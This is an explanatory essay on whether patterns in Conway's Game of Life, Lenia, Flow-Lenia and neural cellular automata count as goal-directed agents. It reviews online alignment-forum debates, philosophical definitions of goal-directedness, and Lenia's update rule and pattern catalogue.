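# Lenia, Flow-Lenia and neural cellular automata as test cases for agency

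## From the Game of Life to continuous and learned cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, under which each cell's next state depends only on its current state and the states of nearby cells. John von Neumann introduced the idea in the 1940s while designing a machine that could build copies of itself, and scientists have since used cellular automata to study how simple local interactions can produce intricate structure. The best-known example is the Game of Life, or "Life", which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised and which became famous in 1970. Life has no players. Once someone chooses the starting state of the grid, the rule determines everything that follows.

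Life is also a common toy world for studying what an agent is. An agent, loosely, is something that acts to bring about certain outcomes. People and animals are agents made of matter that obeys fixed laws, which raises the question of which arrangements of matter are agents and why. Life is simple enough that we can ask this question precisely. However, most Life patterns (localised structures on the grid that keep their identity over time) break when disturbed, which makes them poor examples of agents. Lenia, Flow-Lenia and neural cellular automata are newer relatives of Life with continuous states or learned rules. Some of their patterns can recover from damage, steer around obstacles or regrow a lost part.

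### Life's rule and the glider

The Game of Life runs on an infinite square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All cells update at once, following an update rule that gives each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

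The standard example of what this rule can produce is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that Richard K. Guy found in 1969, when Conway's group was following the evolution of a different five-cell pattern. Here is one full cycle, with live cells as # and the window held still:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
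# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

In the first step, the glider's topmost live cell and the left-hand cell of its row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cells directly above the left end of the row and directly below its middle come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. The dead cell in the centre has five, which is too many. Each later step also has two deaths and two births. After two steps the glider is a mirror image of its original shape, one row lower, and after four it has its original shape again, one cell down and one cell to the right.

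The cells stay in place as a glider moves, with different cells forming its pattern in turn. The word "glider" now means any pattern in a cellular automaton that moves across the grid while keeping its form. In Life, gliders also serve as signals. Hobbyists and researchers have combined them with other patterns to build logic gates and whole computers, and Life can in principle run any computation that a Turing machine can.

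### Attractors and basins

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into and stays in. The inside of the bowl is the basin of attraction, all the states from which the system ends up in that attractor. If two bowls sit side by side, a small disturbance leaves the marble in its bowl and it rolls back to the bottom, while a disturbance that pushes it over the rim sends it to the bottom of the other bowl.

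Life has attractors too, and small ones can be worked out by hand. Four live cells in a two-by-two square, called a block, never change, since each has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. If one cell is removed, the remaining three survive with two live neighbours each, and the empty corner has three and comes alive. This restores the block in one step, so a block with one cell missing lies in the block's basin. If two cells are removed, the other two die at once, so that pattern lies in the basin of the empty grid. Reaching an attractor can take much longer. A small pattern called "die hard" lasts 130 steps before its last cell dies.

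A glider counts as an attractor if one ignores its position, because its shape cycles through the same four arrangements. Removing a single cell can push it out of its basin of attraction. If the topmost cell of the glider at step 0 above is erased, the remaining cells settle after three steps into a beehive, a ring of six live cells that does not change.

Some Life patterns, such as the block, can recover from some kinds of damage. Continuous and learned automata may differ from Life in how much disturbance a pattern can survive and in how complicated a pattern can be and still survive it.

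### Why people who study agency use Life

Life is attractive as a test case for agency for two reasons. First, an observer knows the whole rule and the state of every cell, so an explanation cannot depend on anything hidden. Second, any agent in Life must be made of the same cells as its surroundings. Textbook models usually place the agent outside its world, receiving observations through one channel and sending actions through another. A pattern in Life has no such channels, and only its persistence marks the boundary between it and the world. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, a study of patterns in Lenia, hold that the same is true of living things, since every embodied agent is fundamentally a pattern in some excitable medium.

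Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, added more practical reasons in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022). Life is deterministic, so experiments replicate cleanly. Like physics, it has object-like patterns and a maximum speed at which effects can spread. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and Altair counted half a dozen uses of Life in their work, beginning with a 2019 set of safety tests by Wainwright and Eckersley. Amateurs took an interest earlier. The *Cellular automata* index page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, includes a question about Life and AI from June 2011.

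Alex Flint's post *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021) prompted much of the later discussion. Flint imagines a Life grid 10³⁰ cells on a side, where you choose the starting state of one corner 10²⁰ cells on a side, or one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The rest starts at random, and you do not get to see it. His "control question" is whether you can set up the corner so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the whole grid looks roughly like a giant smiley face. One conceivable way is to build an AI out of Life cells, with sensors, a model of its surroundings and a means of acting on them. Flint then proposes the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than the one it started in does so by perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's.

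In the comments on the post, Richard Kennaway pointed out that the random region might happen to contain a copy of your corner, rotated 180 degrees, and otherwise be empty. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever, so it could never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore amended the question to require success in at least 99 per cent of possible surroundings. Other commenters doubted that success would require an AI. One of them, itaibn0, distinguished the intelligence that goes into designing a pattern from the intelligence of the pattern itself. Random Life settles into much the same debris everywhere, so a designer might hard-code one clever clearing strategy into a machine that would need very little intelligence of its own. This distinction seems to me the most useful in the thread, and it becomes important again when training produces the patterns.

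Flint also remarks that the computers people have built in Life are fragile, and stop working if almost any live cell turns dead at any moment. Oscar Cunningham, who knows the Life hobbyists' work well, explained that the random region would soon settle into "ash", a scatter of small still or oscillating patterns, and that nobody knew how to clear it. He had fired gliders at a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created. This failed, and another commenter, JenniferRM, had got the same "stalagmite of ash" from the same experiment. Dave Greene later reported that hobbyists' experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable, though not foolproof, clearing mechanism look much more likely. Whether Life permits a robust agent is still an open question, but the thread shows that one is not easy to find.

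### The case for other automata

Some commenters concluded that Life was the wrong world to look in. JBlack expected that no starting pattern in Life could withstand random surroundings, and thought it very likely that some other automata support arbitrary computation and are much less fragile. Three people made the detailed proposals.

Under Flint's post, a commenter with the username "the gears to ascension" suggested Lenia. Because Lenia is smooth, a change at the level of single cells takes many steps to complete and can unfold at several spatial scales at once. The commenter conceded that this might also make Lenia harder to study, and went on to list what gliders have in SmoothLife, a close relative of Lenia:

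- free motion relative to other gliders
- smooth state spaces
- complex phenomena that one can abstract into simpler ones, which is a difficulty of real physics that a testbed ought to reproduce
- the potential for training by gradient descent

A glider in Life can travel only along diagonals, at one cell every four steps. A continuous rule with round neighbourhoods has no preferred directions, or nearly none, so a pattern can move freely in any direction. Its speed still depends on the rule and on the pattern's shape.

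Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would alter the result, shifts every number slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats. It does not work on Life, because a cell is either alive or dead and cannot change by a small amount. Continuous states and a smooth rule make the method usable, so a researcher can search for a pattern with a chosen behaviour instead of waiting to come across one.

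Rory Greig, a research engineer in AI safety who posts as rorygreig, made a similar case under Altair's post when someone asked about continuous automata. He said they seem to support much more robust and complex behaviour than discrete ones, or at least make it easier to find, and so look less like toys. They can also be differentiable, which makes search more efficient, and he cited a study that had used this to learn robust "agents" in Lenia. He hoped to repeat that study and then look for a measure of abstraction that would pick out the agents automatically. He said that much of his motivation was fascination with the systems, and he did not claim that this was the most promising direction for alignment research.

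Evan Hubinger, who posts as "evhub", pointed Flint to neural cellular automata, whose makers seemed to him to be attempting something close to the control question. Flint had found that work "totally wild", but as he recalled it, the training adjusts the automaton's rule, whereas the control question is about what one can build under a fixed rule.

That reply matters for everything that follows, because if training shapes the laws of a world until they produce a lizard, the lizard may regrow its tail more because of those laws than because of anything about the lizard itself. This is itaibn0's distinction, with the training process in place of the designer. The regrowth is still real, but it may be evidence about the laws more than about the lizard. The same caution applies to Lenia whenever a search adjusts the rule as well as the starting pattern.

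Altair and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted to move instead towards automata that resemble physics more closely. Christiano pointed out that Life lacks conservation laws and reversibility. In a reversible automaton, every state of the whole grid has exactly one predecessor, but in Life the intact block and the block with a missing corner both lead to the intact block. Cunningham suggested Critters, an existing reversible automaton, as a candidate.

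Reversibility makes recovery from damage harder. On a finite grid with a reversible rule, every state eventually recurs, as Altair notes, so the grid as a whole never settles into an attractor the way a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Part of the grid can still recover, but only if the trace of the damage ends up elsewhere. Lenia and neural cellular automata don't have this constraint. Their rules can erase the difference between a damaged pattern and a whole one, which probably explains some of the patterns' robustness.

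### Lenia, neural cellular automata and Flow-Lenia

Attempts to make Life continuous predate this debate. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) traces them through CAPOW (1999), Larger-than-Life (2001), RealLife (2007) and SmoothLife (2011), which variously enlarged the neighbourhood, shortened the time step or refined the grid. SmoothLife and Lenia were developed independently but turned out strikingly similar, according to *Lenia* (Chan, 2018). HEGL's *Continuous Cellular Automata*, an introduction from a geometry laboratory in Heidelberg, describes the end point as a system with continuous states, space and time.

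Lenia, which Bert Chan published in 2018, is a family of cellular automata with continuous states, wide ring-shaped neighbourhoods and small time steps. People exploring it have identified more than 400 "species" of pattern, including Orbium. The International Society for Artificial Life describes Orbium as a continuous analogue of the glider in the Game of Life.

In a neural cellular automaton, the update rule is a small neural network, and gradient descent adjusts it until a single live cell grows into a chosen picture. Alexander Mordvintsev and three colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Their online demonstration grew a green lizard, and visitors who erased part of its body with the mouse soon saw it grow back, as Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* recounts.

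Flow-Lenia, which Erwan Plantec and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a version of Lenia in which matter moves between cells and its total amount never changes. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), they also let matter carry the rule's parameters, so several species with different rules can share one grid.

Lenia, Flow-Lenia and neural cellular automata have all produced patterns that look purposeful, whereas a block in the Game of Life that replaces its missing corner does not. It is less clear whether this is a difference in kind. One open question is whether these systems show goal-directedness, a tendency to reach or keep a certain outcome from varied starts and despite disturbances, that Life lacks. Another is whether findings about them carry over to trained neural networks, most of which have no grid, body or shape to repair.

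## What would count as goal-directedness in a cellular automaton

A marble in a bowl is goal-directed by the loose definition, because it reaches the bottom from varied starting points and returns there when pushed. Hardly anyone would say the marble is trying to get there, so a stricter definition needs a criterion that the marble fails. Researchers have proposed several, which differ on whether thermostats and patterns on a grid are goal-directed. Many authors also reserve the word "agency" for something stronger than goal-directedness, in which a system acts on its surroundings to pursue its own goals.

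### Goals as attractors

Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, tried to describe goals without mentioning minds. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a reference page in that tradition, describes them as states of affairs that a control system tries to achieve and maintain despite obstacles or perturbations. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, reviews five marks of such systems. In their usual senses they are:

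- equifinality: different starting states lead to the same end state
- plasticity: the system can reach that state by different routes
- persistence: the system keeps correcting its course when something pushes it off
- concerted action: several parts work together towards the same outcome
- negative feedback: a deviation sets off a change that reduces the deviation

A marble in a bowl shows all of these except perhaps concerted action. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and considers six extra conditions that might exclude the marble without excluding real cases. One condition is that the system must depend on at least two independent variables, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets it, because the band's length changes with temperature. Another is that the system must have two independent restoring forces, as when a mammal's kidneys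 remove water from its blood and its muscles release water into it. A steel pendulum above a magnet also has two such forces. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the blood. Requiring a long and indirect chain of causes fails as well. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which has such a chain but is not goal-directed.

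A Lenia creature's recovery involves many cells and looks far more complex than a marble's return, but if Bedau is right, complexity alone doesn't make it goal-directed.

Heylighen proposes that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor. The marble at rest is at equilibrium and stays there with no upkeep, whereas a flame or a living cell keeps its form only while energy and matter flow through it. This definition excludes the marble, and Heylighen argues that it explains all five marks. The system compensates for a disturbance only if the disturbance leaves it in the same basin of attraction, so a pattern that dies when cut in half may still be goal-directed with respect to smaller injuries.

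The requirement admits some unlikely candidates, such as the vortex in a draining bathtub, which a continual inflow of water sustains. Bedau mentions this vortex as something with no interests of its own. Heylighen can reply that only sufficiently resilient attractors qualify, and that these tend to arise in self-maintaining networks of chemical reactions. Goal-directedness would then be a matter of degree, and the vortex would have very little of it.

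Neither Life nor Lenia has any energy. Live cells consume nothing, and activity appears and vanishes as the rule dictates, though Flow-Lenia does conserve matter. "Far from equilibrium" can therefore apply only by analogy. One rough substitute is to ask whether a pattern lasts only by continually rebuilding itself. A glider does, whereas a block stays unchanged, more like a marble at rest.

Flint's earlier definition does not involve energy. He defines an "optimizing system" as one that evolves towards a small set of target states from a much larger basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. He counts a ball in a valley as an example. He grades such systems by their robustness, meaning how large or varied a disturbance they withstand, and by their retargetability, meaning whether a small change would give them a different target. A thermostat is highly retargetable because you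 can turn its dial, whereas retargeting the ball requires reshaping the valley.

### Goals that the system sets for itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela began by asking what makes something alive. They called a system autopoietic if its processes produce the components, including the boundary, that keep those processes going. Such a system can change in many ways and remain the same system. They used the term "cognitive domain" for the set of disturbances it can survive.

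On a grid, it is possible to count the perturbations a pattern can survive, which make up its cognitive domain. In the Game of Life, for example, there are fifteen ways to erase one or more of the block's four cells. The block recovers from the four that erase a single cell and vanishes after the other eleven. Its full cognitive domain would also include survivable changes that switch on nearby cells, and researchers have mapped much larger sets for the glider and for Lenia creatures. Counting the perturbations a pattern survives does not show whether the pattern does anything to survive them.

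In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set a stricter standard, with three conditions that an agent must meet together. They work in the enactive tradition, which grounds mind in the self-maintenance of living things.

The first criterion is individuality, which means the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer defining the boundary. A cell meets this criterion because it makes its own membrane, but a gas held in by a container does not.

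The second, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. They express it in three equations:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),   p ∈ Q
```

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is all the conditions that shape how the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third adds that the system itself changes some of those conditions, p, over some interval T. For example, a person who dived off a rock and a person who fell are in nearly the same physical situation in mid-air, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing to falling. An agent need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, acts by making small adjustments to its wings.

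The third condition is normativity. The system's activity must be subject to a norm that comes from the system itself, so that the activity can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremor of Parkinson's disease meets the first two conditions but not the third. A kitten warmed by its mother meets the first and third but not the second, because its mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims up a nutrient gradient with energy from its own metabolism meets all three. Barandiaran and colleagues trace its norm to precariousness. The bacterium must keep working to go on existing, so some outcomes are bad for it regardless of any observer.

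On a grid, S is the pattern's cells and E is all the others. The same rule governs both, and no pattern can change it, so p can only be something like the pattern's heading, speed or shape. A lone glider always keeps its heading. Some Lenia creatures turn when they meet an obstacle, but a ball also changes direction when it hits a wall. To call the turn steering, an experimenter would have to show that it depends on the creature's state in a way that helps it survive.

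In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama give a later account that is closer to the attractor view. They describe goals as transient attractors in an organism's sensing and moving, linked as means and ends to how the organism maintains itself. The marble's attractor does not fit this account because it is permanent and is not a means to any further end.

Bedau thinks the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl is not goal-directed because it does nothing any good. If the marble and bowl were built into an animal as an organ of balance, the same motion would serve the animal's goal, although its physics would be unchanged. He says plants and animals have interests and stones and solar systems do not, but that explaining why would take a theory of value. Without one, no experiment on a Lenia creature could show whether its survival is good for it. Barandiaran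 and colleagues at least offer a criterion we can check, which is whether the pattern's own activity keeps it in existence.

### Goals that the observer supplies

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires less. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Ball (2023) illustrates this in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* with a pigeon and a cannonball dropped from a tower. Newton's laws predict where the cannonball lands, but to predict what the pigeon does, it is much more useful to assume that the bird does not want to hit the ground. The stance leaves open whether the goal exists anywhere inside the pigeon.

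*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. One measure it criticises, by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a decision as more goal-directed the better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises some quantity. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every choice is now equally good, so the score cannot distinguish a mouse that wants the black hole from one that doesn't. The marble is in much the same position, since every route leads to the bottom.

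Their broader objection is that the same behavior fits goals described at many levels of detail. A mouse running through a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and adding detail produces ever more candidates. They conclude that a score of goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

The granularity problem arises in work on Lenia. Cool and colleagues count a disturbed creature as recovered when its distance from its typical form, averaged over five consecutive frames, falls within the range for undisturbed specimens. They compute this distance by sorting each form's active cell values from highest to lowest and comparing the two lists, ignoring where the cells lie on the grid. They acknowledge that two different forms can share one list, although the measure reliably separated creatures from blank grids, runaway growth and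 transformed shapes. It is therefore unclear whether a recovered creature maintains its shape or only its distribution of cell values. The experimenters' choice of measure determines what counts as the goal, but whether the creature returns to it is a fact about the grid.

The observer-relative view of goals has limits. Bedau objects that goals cannot depend on anyone's interest, because undiscovered forms of life have goals that nobody cares about, and because caring about a marble would not give it a goal. This works against the claim that human attention creates goals. It works less well against Dennett, who asks only whether assuming a goal improves prediction, which it can do even for a creature nobody has ever seen.

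Biologists are having the same argument about organisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for flexible behaviour. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program". Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work they criticised, replies that agency is a testable hypothesis about how organisms regulate themselves and implies no conscious intention.

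### Staying viable and acting ahead

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept part of the attractor account but stop it short of agency. They argue that stable or recurrent behaviour is too common to serve as the test, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show it. What differs is where the norms behind that behaviour come from. Their theory separates four conditions that other writers often run together:

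- autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints that make it work, such as enzymes and membranes, while matter passes through it
- goal-directedness: the system's activity favours its own viability, meaning its continued existence as an organised whole
- agency: the system anticipates, and changes how it interacts with its surroundings in the light of possible futures
- open-endedness: the system can rebuild the very variables and norms that define what its future viability consists in

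They present these as a partial order and reject the idea that every system moves through them in the same sequence. For automata, the useful distinction is between the second condition and the third. A pattern that regains its form after damage may satisfy the second, but the third would require evidence that something inside the pattern acts on what is likely to happen next. Lenia cells sense their neighbours at a distance, so a creature can begin to turn before its body reaches an obstacle. This is a response to a present signal and is not, by itself, anticipation.

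### Four systems compared

The four systems in the table are a marble in a bowl, a thermostat that heats a room, a Life glider and a Lenia creature that can recover from damage. The definitions come mostly from biology and philosophy, so the verdicts on the last two systems are inferences from those definitions, not direct judgments from the sources.

| System | Far-from-equilibrium attractor? | Individual, active, with its own norms? | Easier to predict by assuming a goal? | Keeps itself viable, or anticipates? |
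|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No, it comes to rest | No | No, gravity predicts just as well | Neither |
| Thermostat | Yes, it keeps the room warmer than outdoors | No, people set its boundary and its norm | Yes | Neither, its purpose is its user's |
| Life glider | By analogy, with a small basin | Perhaps an individual, but not active | Barely | Persists, with little sign of regulation |
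| Lenia creature | By analogy, and it recovers from many disturbances | Perhaps an individual that can fail; activity in dispute | Yes, within its basin | Perhaps viable, no clear anticipation |

The accounts disagree most about the thermostat. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group, lists thermostats, hearts and immune cells among systems with goals. The intentional stance lets you predict that the thermostat will switch on the heating when the room gets cold, even if you know nothing about its wiring. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that it has no norm of its own, and López-Díaz and Gershenson regard its function as something a user or designer assigns.

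A thermostat controls something outside itself but does nothing to maintain itself, whereas a Lenia creature maintains itself but controls little outside itself. A bacterium does both, which is why the enactive account treats it as a model case. Whether the thermostat or the creature seems more agent-like depends on whether one cares more about control or self-maintenance.

The glider and the Lenia creature differ mostly in degree on these tests. Both are attractors, if one ignores position and heading, and both can be destroyed. The creature's advantage is in how much disturbance it survives and whether its responses vary usefully with the disturbance, both of which can be measured. Whether either property amounts to agency depends on the definition of agency, which more measurements can't settle.

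### Is the goal in the pattern or in the rule?

The main objection to calling such patterns agents is that the rule of the grid may explain their behavior, including the trained lizard's regrown tail. The goal might also lie in the designer's loss, the number that training reduces, which measures how far the grid is from the picture the designer wants. A similar objection applies to untrained patterns. According to Cool and colleagues, each Lenia creature is an attractor within a particular set of rules, and searching for new creatures means searching through rules and starting states together.

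The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Bedau quotes, sharpens the objection with the example of a steam engine. A Watt governor has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces its steam supply. Nagel held that the engine and governor are goal-directed with respect to a certain speed because someone has coupled them, and that they would not be if a law of nature linked the arms to the engine's speed. In a cellular automaton, the update rule plays the part of the laws of nature, and training may have written the regrowth into it. Ball similarly credits robots only with a "pseudo-agency" because the goal comes from the designer.

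Ball also reports an argument by the philosopher Álvaro Moreno that cellular automata lack true agency because their individual components have no goals. The same argument would deny agency to bacteria, since their molecules have no goals either. Ball notes that nobody denies that animals have emotions just because atoms lack them.

Nagel's remark is harder to answer, but it does not settle the matter. The rule of Life is not defined in terms of blocks. A block regains its missing corner because of the rule and the arrangement of the three remaining cells, much as a governor works because of physics and the way its parts connect. Bedau adds that a marble's return also depends on structure, since the marble no longer returns if you shatter the bowl, so dependence on structure is not enough to make a goal genuine. An outside origin does not by itself rule out goal-directedness. DiFrisco points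 out that natural selection produced the goal-directedness of organisms, and a woodpecker's search for grubs is still its own.

The woodpecker differs from the lizard in that the same physics supports woodpeckers, grubs and bacteria, each of which maintains a different form. One could test for this in a cellular automaton by keeping the rule fixed, taking two different patterns that are stable under it, and damaging both in the same way. If each regrows its own form, the surviving cells must carry the information about what to restore. If both turn into the same form, the rule determines the outcome, and "the pattern's goal" is a misleading name for it. A stronger test would be to edit a pattern slightly and then damage it. If the edited form regrows, the target lies in the pattern's state, and the pattern is retargetable in Flint's sense. If changing the target always requires retraining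 the rule, the target lies in the rule.

Patterns in Conway's Game of Life pass the first version of this test. A block regrows a missing corner, while an eater, a seven-cell pattern that destroys gliders arriving from the right direction, regains its own different shape under the same rule. A positive result therefore shows where the goal is located, but it distinguishes a Lenia creature from a block only if the creature can also survive a wide range of damage.

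Another test is to keep the pattern and vary the rule. If a creature survives only at one finely chosen setting, that setting explains much of its survival. The comparison is cleaner in Flow-Lenia, where matter can carry its own rule parameters, so part of the rule belongs to the pattern.

The designer's loss scores only certain outcomes under certain conditions, so an experimenter can test whether it explains a pattern's regrowth by running the automaton for longer than training did, inflicting a new kind of damage or adding obstacles. If regrowth fails just beyond the training conditions, the loss explains most of it. A sharper test puts the pattern where it cannot both form the trained picture and survive, such as a gap too narrow for the full shape. If it grows into the picture and dies, it is following its training target. If it settles into a smaller form and lasts, it is maintaining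 itself, which comes closer to what López-Díaz and Gershenson mean by goal-directedness.

People who catalogue Lenia creatures select among them, even when nobody has trained the creatures. Cool and colleagues chose four that were already stable, so their stability is no surprise. Nobody had selected them for coping with patches of the grid that their cells cannot sense, yet three of the four tended to turn away from such patches. A designer's loss function cannot explain that behaviour, but the automaton's update rule might.

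## Lenia's rules and how its patterns were found and analysed

Whether Lenia's update rule can account for the behaviour of its creatures depends on how the rule works, and the rule is short enough to follow by hand. Each cell holds a number between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). At every step, a program does the following for all cells at once:

1. It takes a weighted average of the cells around each cell, out to a radius that is often 13 cells. The weights make up the kernel, K. They are zero at the cell itself, rise to a peak halfway out and fall back to zero at the edge, which makes a ring. The result is the cell's potential, U.
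2. It converts the potential into a growth rate between −1 and +1, using a narrow bell-shaped curve.
3. It multiplies the growth rate by a small time step, dt, often 0.1, and adds the result to the cell's state.
4. It clips the new state, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

```
U = K * A
G(u) = 2 exp( −(u − m)² / (2s²) ) − 1
A(t + dt) = clip( A(t) + dt · G(U), 0, 1 )
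```

Here A is the whole grid, and the star stands for taking the weighted average at every cell, an operation that mathematicians call convolution. Growth is fastest when the potential equals m, and s sets the width of the curve. A common setting for Orbium, the best-known Lenia glider, is m = 0.15 and s = 0.015. With those values and dt = 0.1, a cell that starts at 0.50 changes as follows in one step:

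| Potential u | Growth G(u) | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.400 |
| 0.135 | +0.21 | 0.521 |
| 0.150 | +1.00 | 0.600 |
| 0.165 | +0.21 | 0.521 |
| 0.180 | −0.73 | 0.427 |
| 0.300 | −1.00 | 0.400 |

Growth is positive only when the potential lies between about 0.132 and 0.168, less than 4 per cent of its possible range. A cell's state falls when there is too little or too much around it. Empty space stays empty because its growth rate is −1 and clipping holds its state at 0.

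Calcaterra and Boldt (2022) point out in *Existence of Life in Lenia* that Conway's rule fits the same form. Each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of ½. Growth is +1 when the weighted sum is from 2.5 to 3.5 and −1 otherwise, and dt is 1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours then has a sum of 2.5 or 3.5 and survives, and a dead cell with three has a sum of 3 and comes alive. In every other case the sum is outside this range, so the cell dies or stays dead.

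### How a pattern moves

Lenia's rule changes the density at each cell without moving any between cells, so a glider has to move the way Life's does, by growing at the front and dying at the back. If a pattern slides to the right at speed v without changing shape, its density must satisfy dA/dt = −v · dA/dx, rising near the leading edge and falling near the trailing edge. The pattern can therefore travel only if its own density, averaged over the ring, puts the potential inside the growth band along the front edge and outside it along the back, so that cells grow and decay at the rates v requires.

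A perfectly round pattern cannot travel. The rule treats all directions alike, so the pattern's potential is also round and it grows equally on every side. In *Lenia*, Chan measured the distance between a pattern's centre of mass and the centre of its growth, and compared how different shapes move. Patterns with matching left and right halves but different fronts and backs tend to travel, while those with radial symmetry mostly stay put or spin. He proposed the hypothesis "Symmetry provides stability; asymmetry provides motility."

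When Chan rotated an Orbium by 77 degrees, its form did not visibly change. A glider's heading is therefore set by its own shape, not by the rule. The heading is not in itself a goal, because if a collision turns an Orbium, the new heading works equally well under the rule and nothing brings the glider back to its old one.

### Chan's catalogue

Chan sorted his 400-odd species into 18 families, with names such as Orbidae ("disk bugs") and Scutidae ("shield bugs"). Two patterns belong to the same species if one can morph smoothly into the other as the parameters change. He found most of the species through interactive evolutionary computation, in which a program generates variants and a person chooses which to keep. Sometimes he started from random patches and isolated whatever held together. At other times he took a known pattern and changed m or s until it died or became something new. He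 also edited patterns by hand, for example by flipping one side, and then adjusted the parameters until the result was stable. He tried having a program step through parameter values, but found this ineffective without a way for it to recognise patterns. He selected patterns for survival, long-term stability, novelty and looks.

The catalogue shows that Lenia supports a great variety of patterns, but not how often durable ones arise, since Chan discarded the ones that died. Each species exists only within its own range of parameters, which Chan calls its niche. Some niches overlap, but Davis, an independent researcher, observes that any one setting typically supports only one or a few basic patterns. This makes it harder to separate what the pattern contributes from what the rule contributes.

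Chan later extended the rule to several kernels, several layers of cells that affect each other, and three or more dimensions. Such a rule can have 105 parameters and a single pattern 24,000 cell values, so searching by hand became impractical. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* describes programs that generate or mutate rules and patterns, discard any pattern that vanishes or fills the grid, and pass the rest to a person. One rule they found, which Chan calls "Aquarium", supports several stable patterns, of which some travel straight, some circle and some stay still. These differences must come from the patterns, since they all follow the same rule.

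### What Chan claimed about resilience

Chan contrasts "fragile" patterns in Life with "resilient" ones in Lenia, which he says can absorb deformations, adapt to changed parameters and survive head-on collisions. Some of his evidence concerns the rule more than the patterns, since an Orbium that survives being flipped or rotated shows only that the rule has no preferred direction.

Chan also ran tests that come closer to damaging a pattern. He shrank an Orbium from a kernel radius of 185 cells to 15, then enlarged it again, which left it blocky. The blocks smoothed out and the original form returned. He also took species that are naturally a little lopsided and mirrored one half to make them perfectly symmetrical. They stayed symmetrical until he disturbed them slightly, for example by rotating them one degree, and then slowly became lopsided again. This return to a particular form from a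 different starting state is what we would expect if the form is an attractor.

His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that each lump of density produces a ring of potential around itself. Potential peaks where these rings overlap, and the peaks determine where lumps can persist. The lumps thus hold one another in place. If one shifts a little, the others still supply most of the potential that supports it.

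These are mostly single demonstrations on selected species, and Chan did not count how many kinds of damage a pattern survives. He also reports that some species last only a few hundred cycles, that some turn into other species after a slight disturbance, and that nobody can tell which type a pattern belongs to without running it for a long time. He writes that we can never be completely sure that even Orbium will not eventually die out.

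### Vanishing, exploding and the edge between them

According to *Lenia and Expanded Universe*, only the Orbidae, one of the 18 families in the original Lenia, survive some collisions, while patterns of other species lose their organisation and die. When two Orbium collide, the outcome depends on their positions and the angle at which they meet. They may deflect each other, fuse, or settle into travelling side by side. One may absorb the other, both may evaporate, or the combined mass may grow without limit. Survival after a collision becomes common only in the extended rules with several kernels or layers.

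*Continuous Game of Life* (2026) describes Lenia's gliders as metastable, meaning local structures that coexist with stable states of the whole grid. They can survive small disturbances, but when they interact they readily vanish or explode into a pattern that fills the grid. Flow-Lenia prevents both outcomes by conserving the total amount of matter. Chan uses "metastable" differently, for a pattern that a slight disturbance turns into another pattern.

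Searches through the space of rules support this picture. In *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Papadopoulos, Doat and colleagues (2024) generated 200 rules on the boundary between rules where activity dies out and rules where it persists. Moving patterns were not uncommon there, whereas a random search through the parameters hardly ever finds one. But small changes to the parameters usually killed these patterns or made them prone to set off runaway growth.

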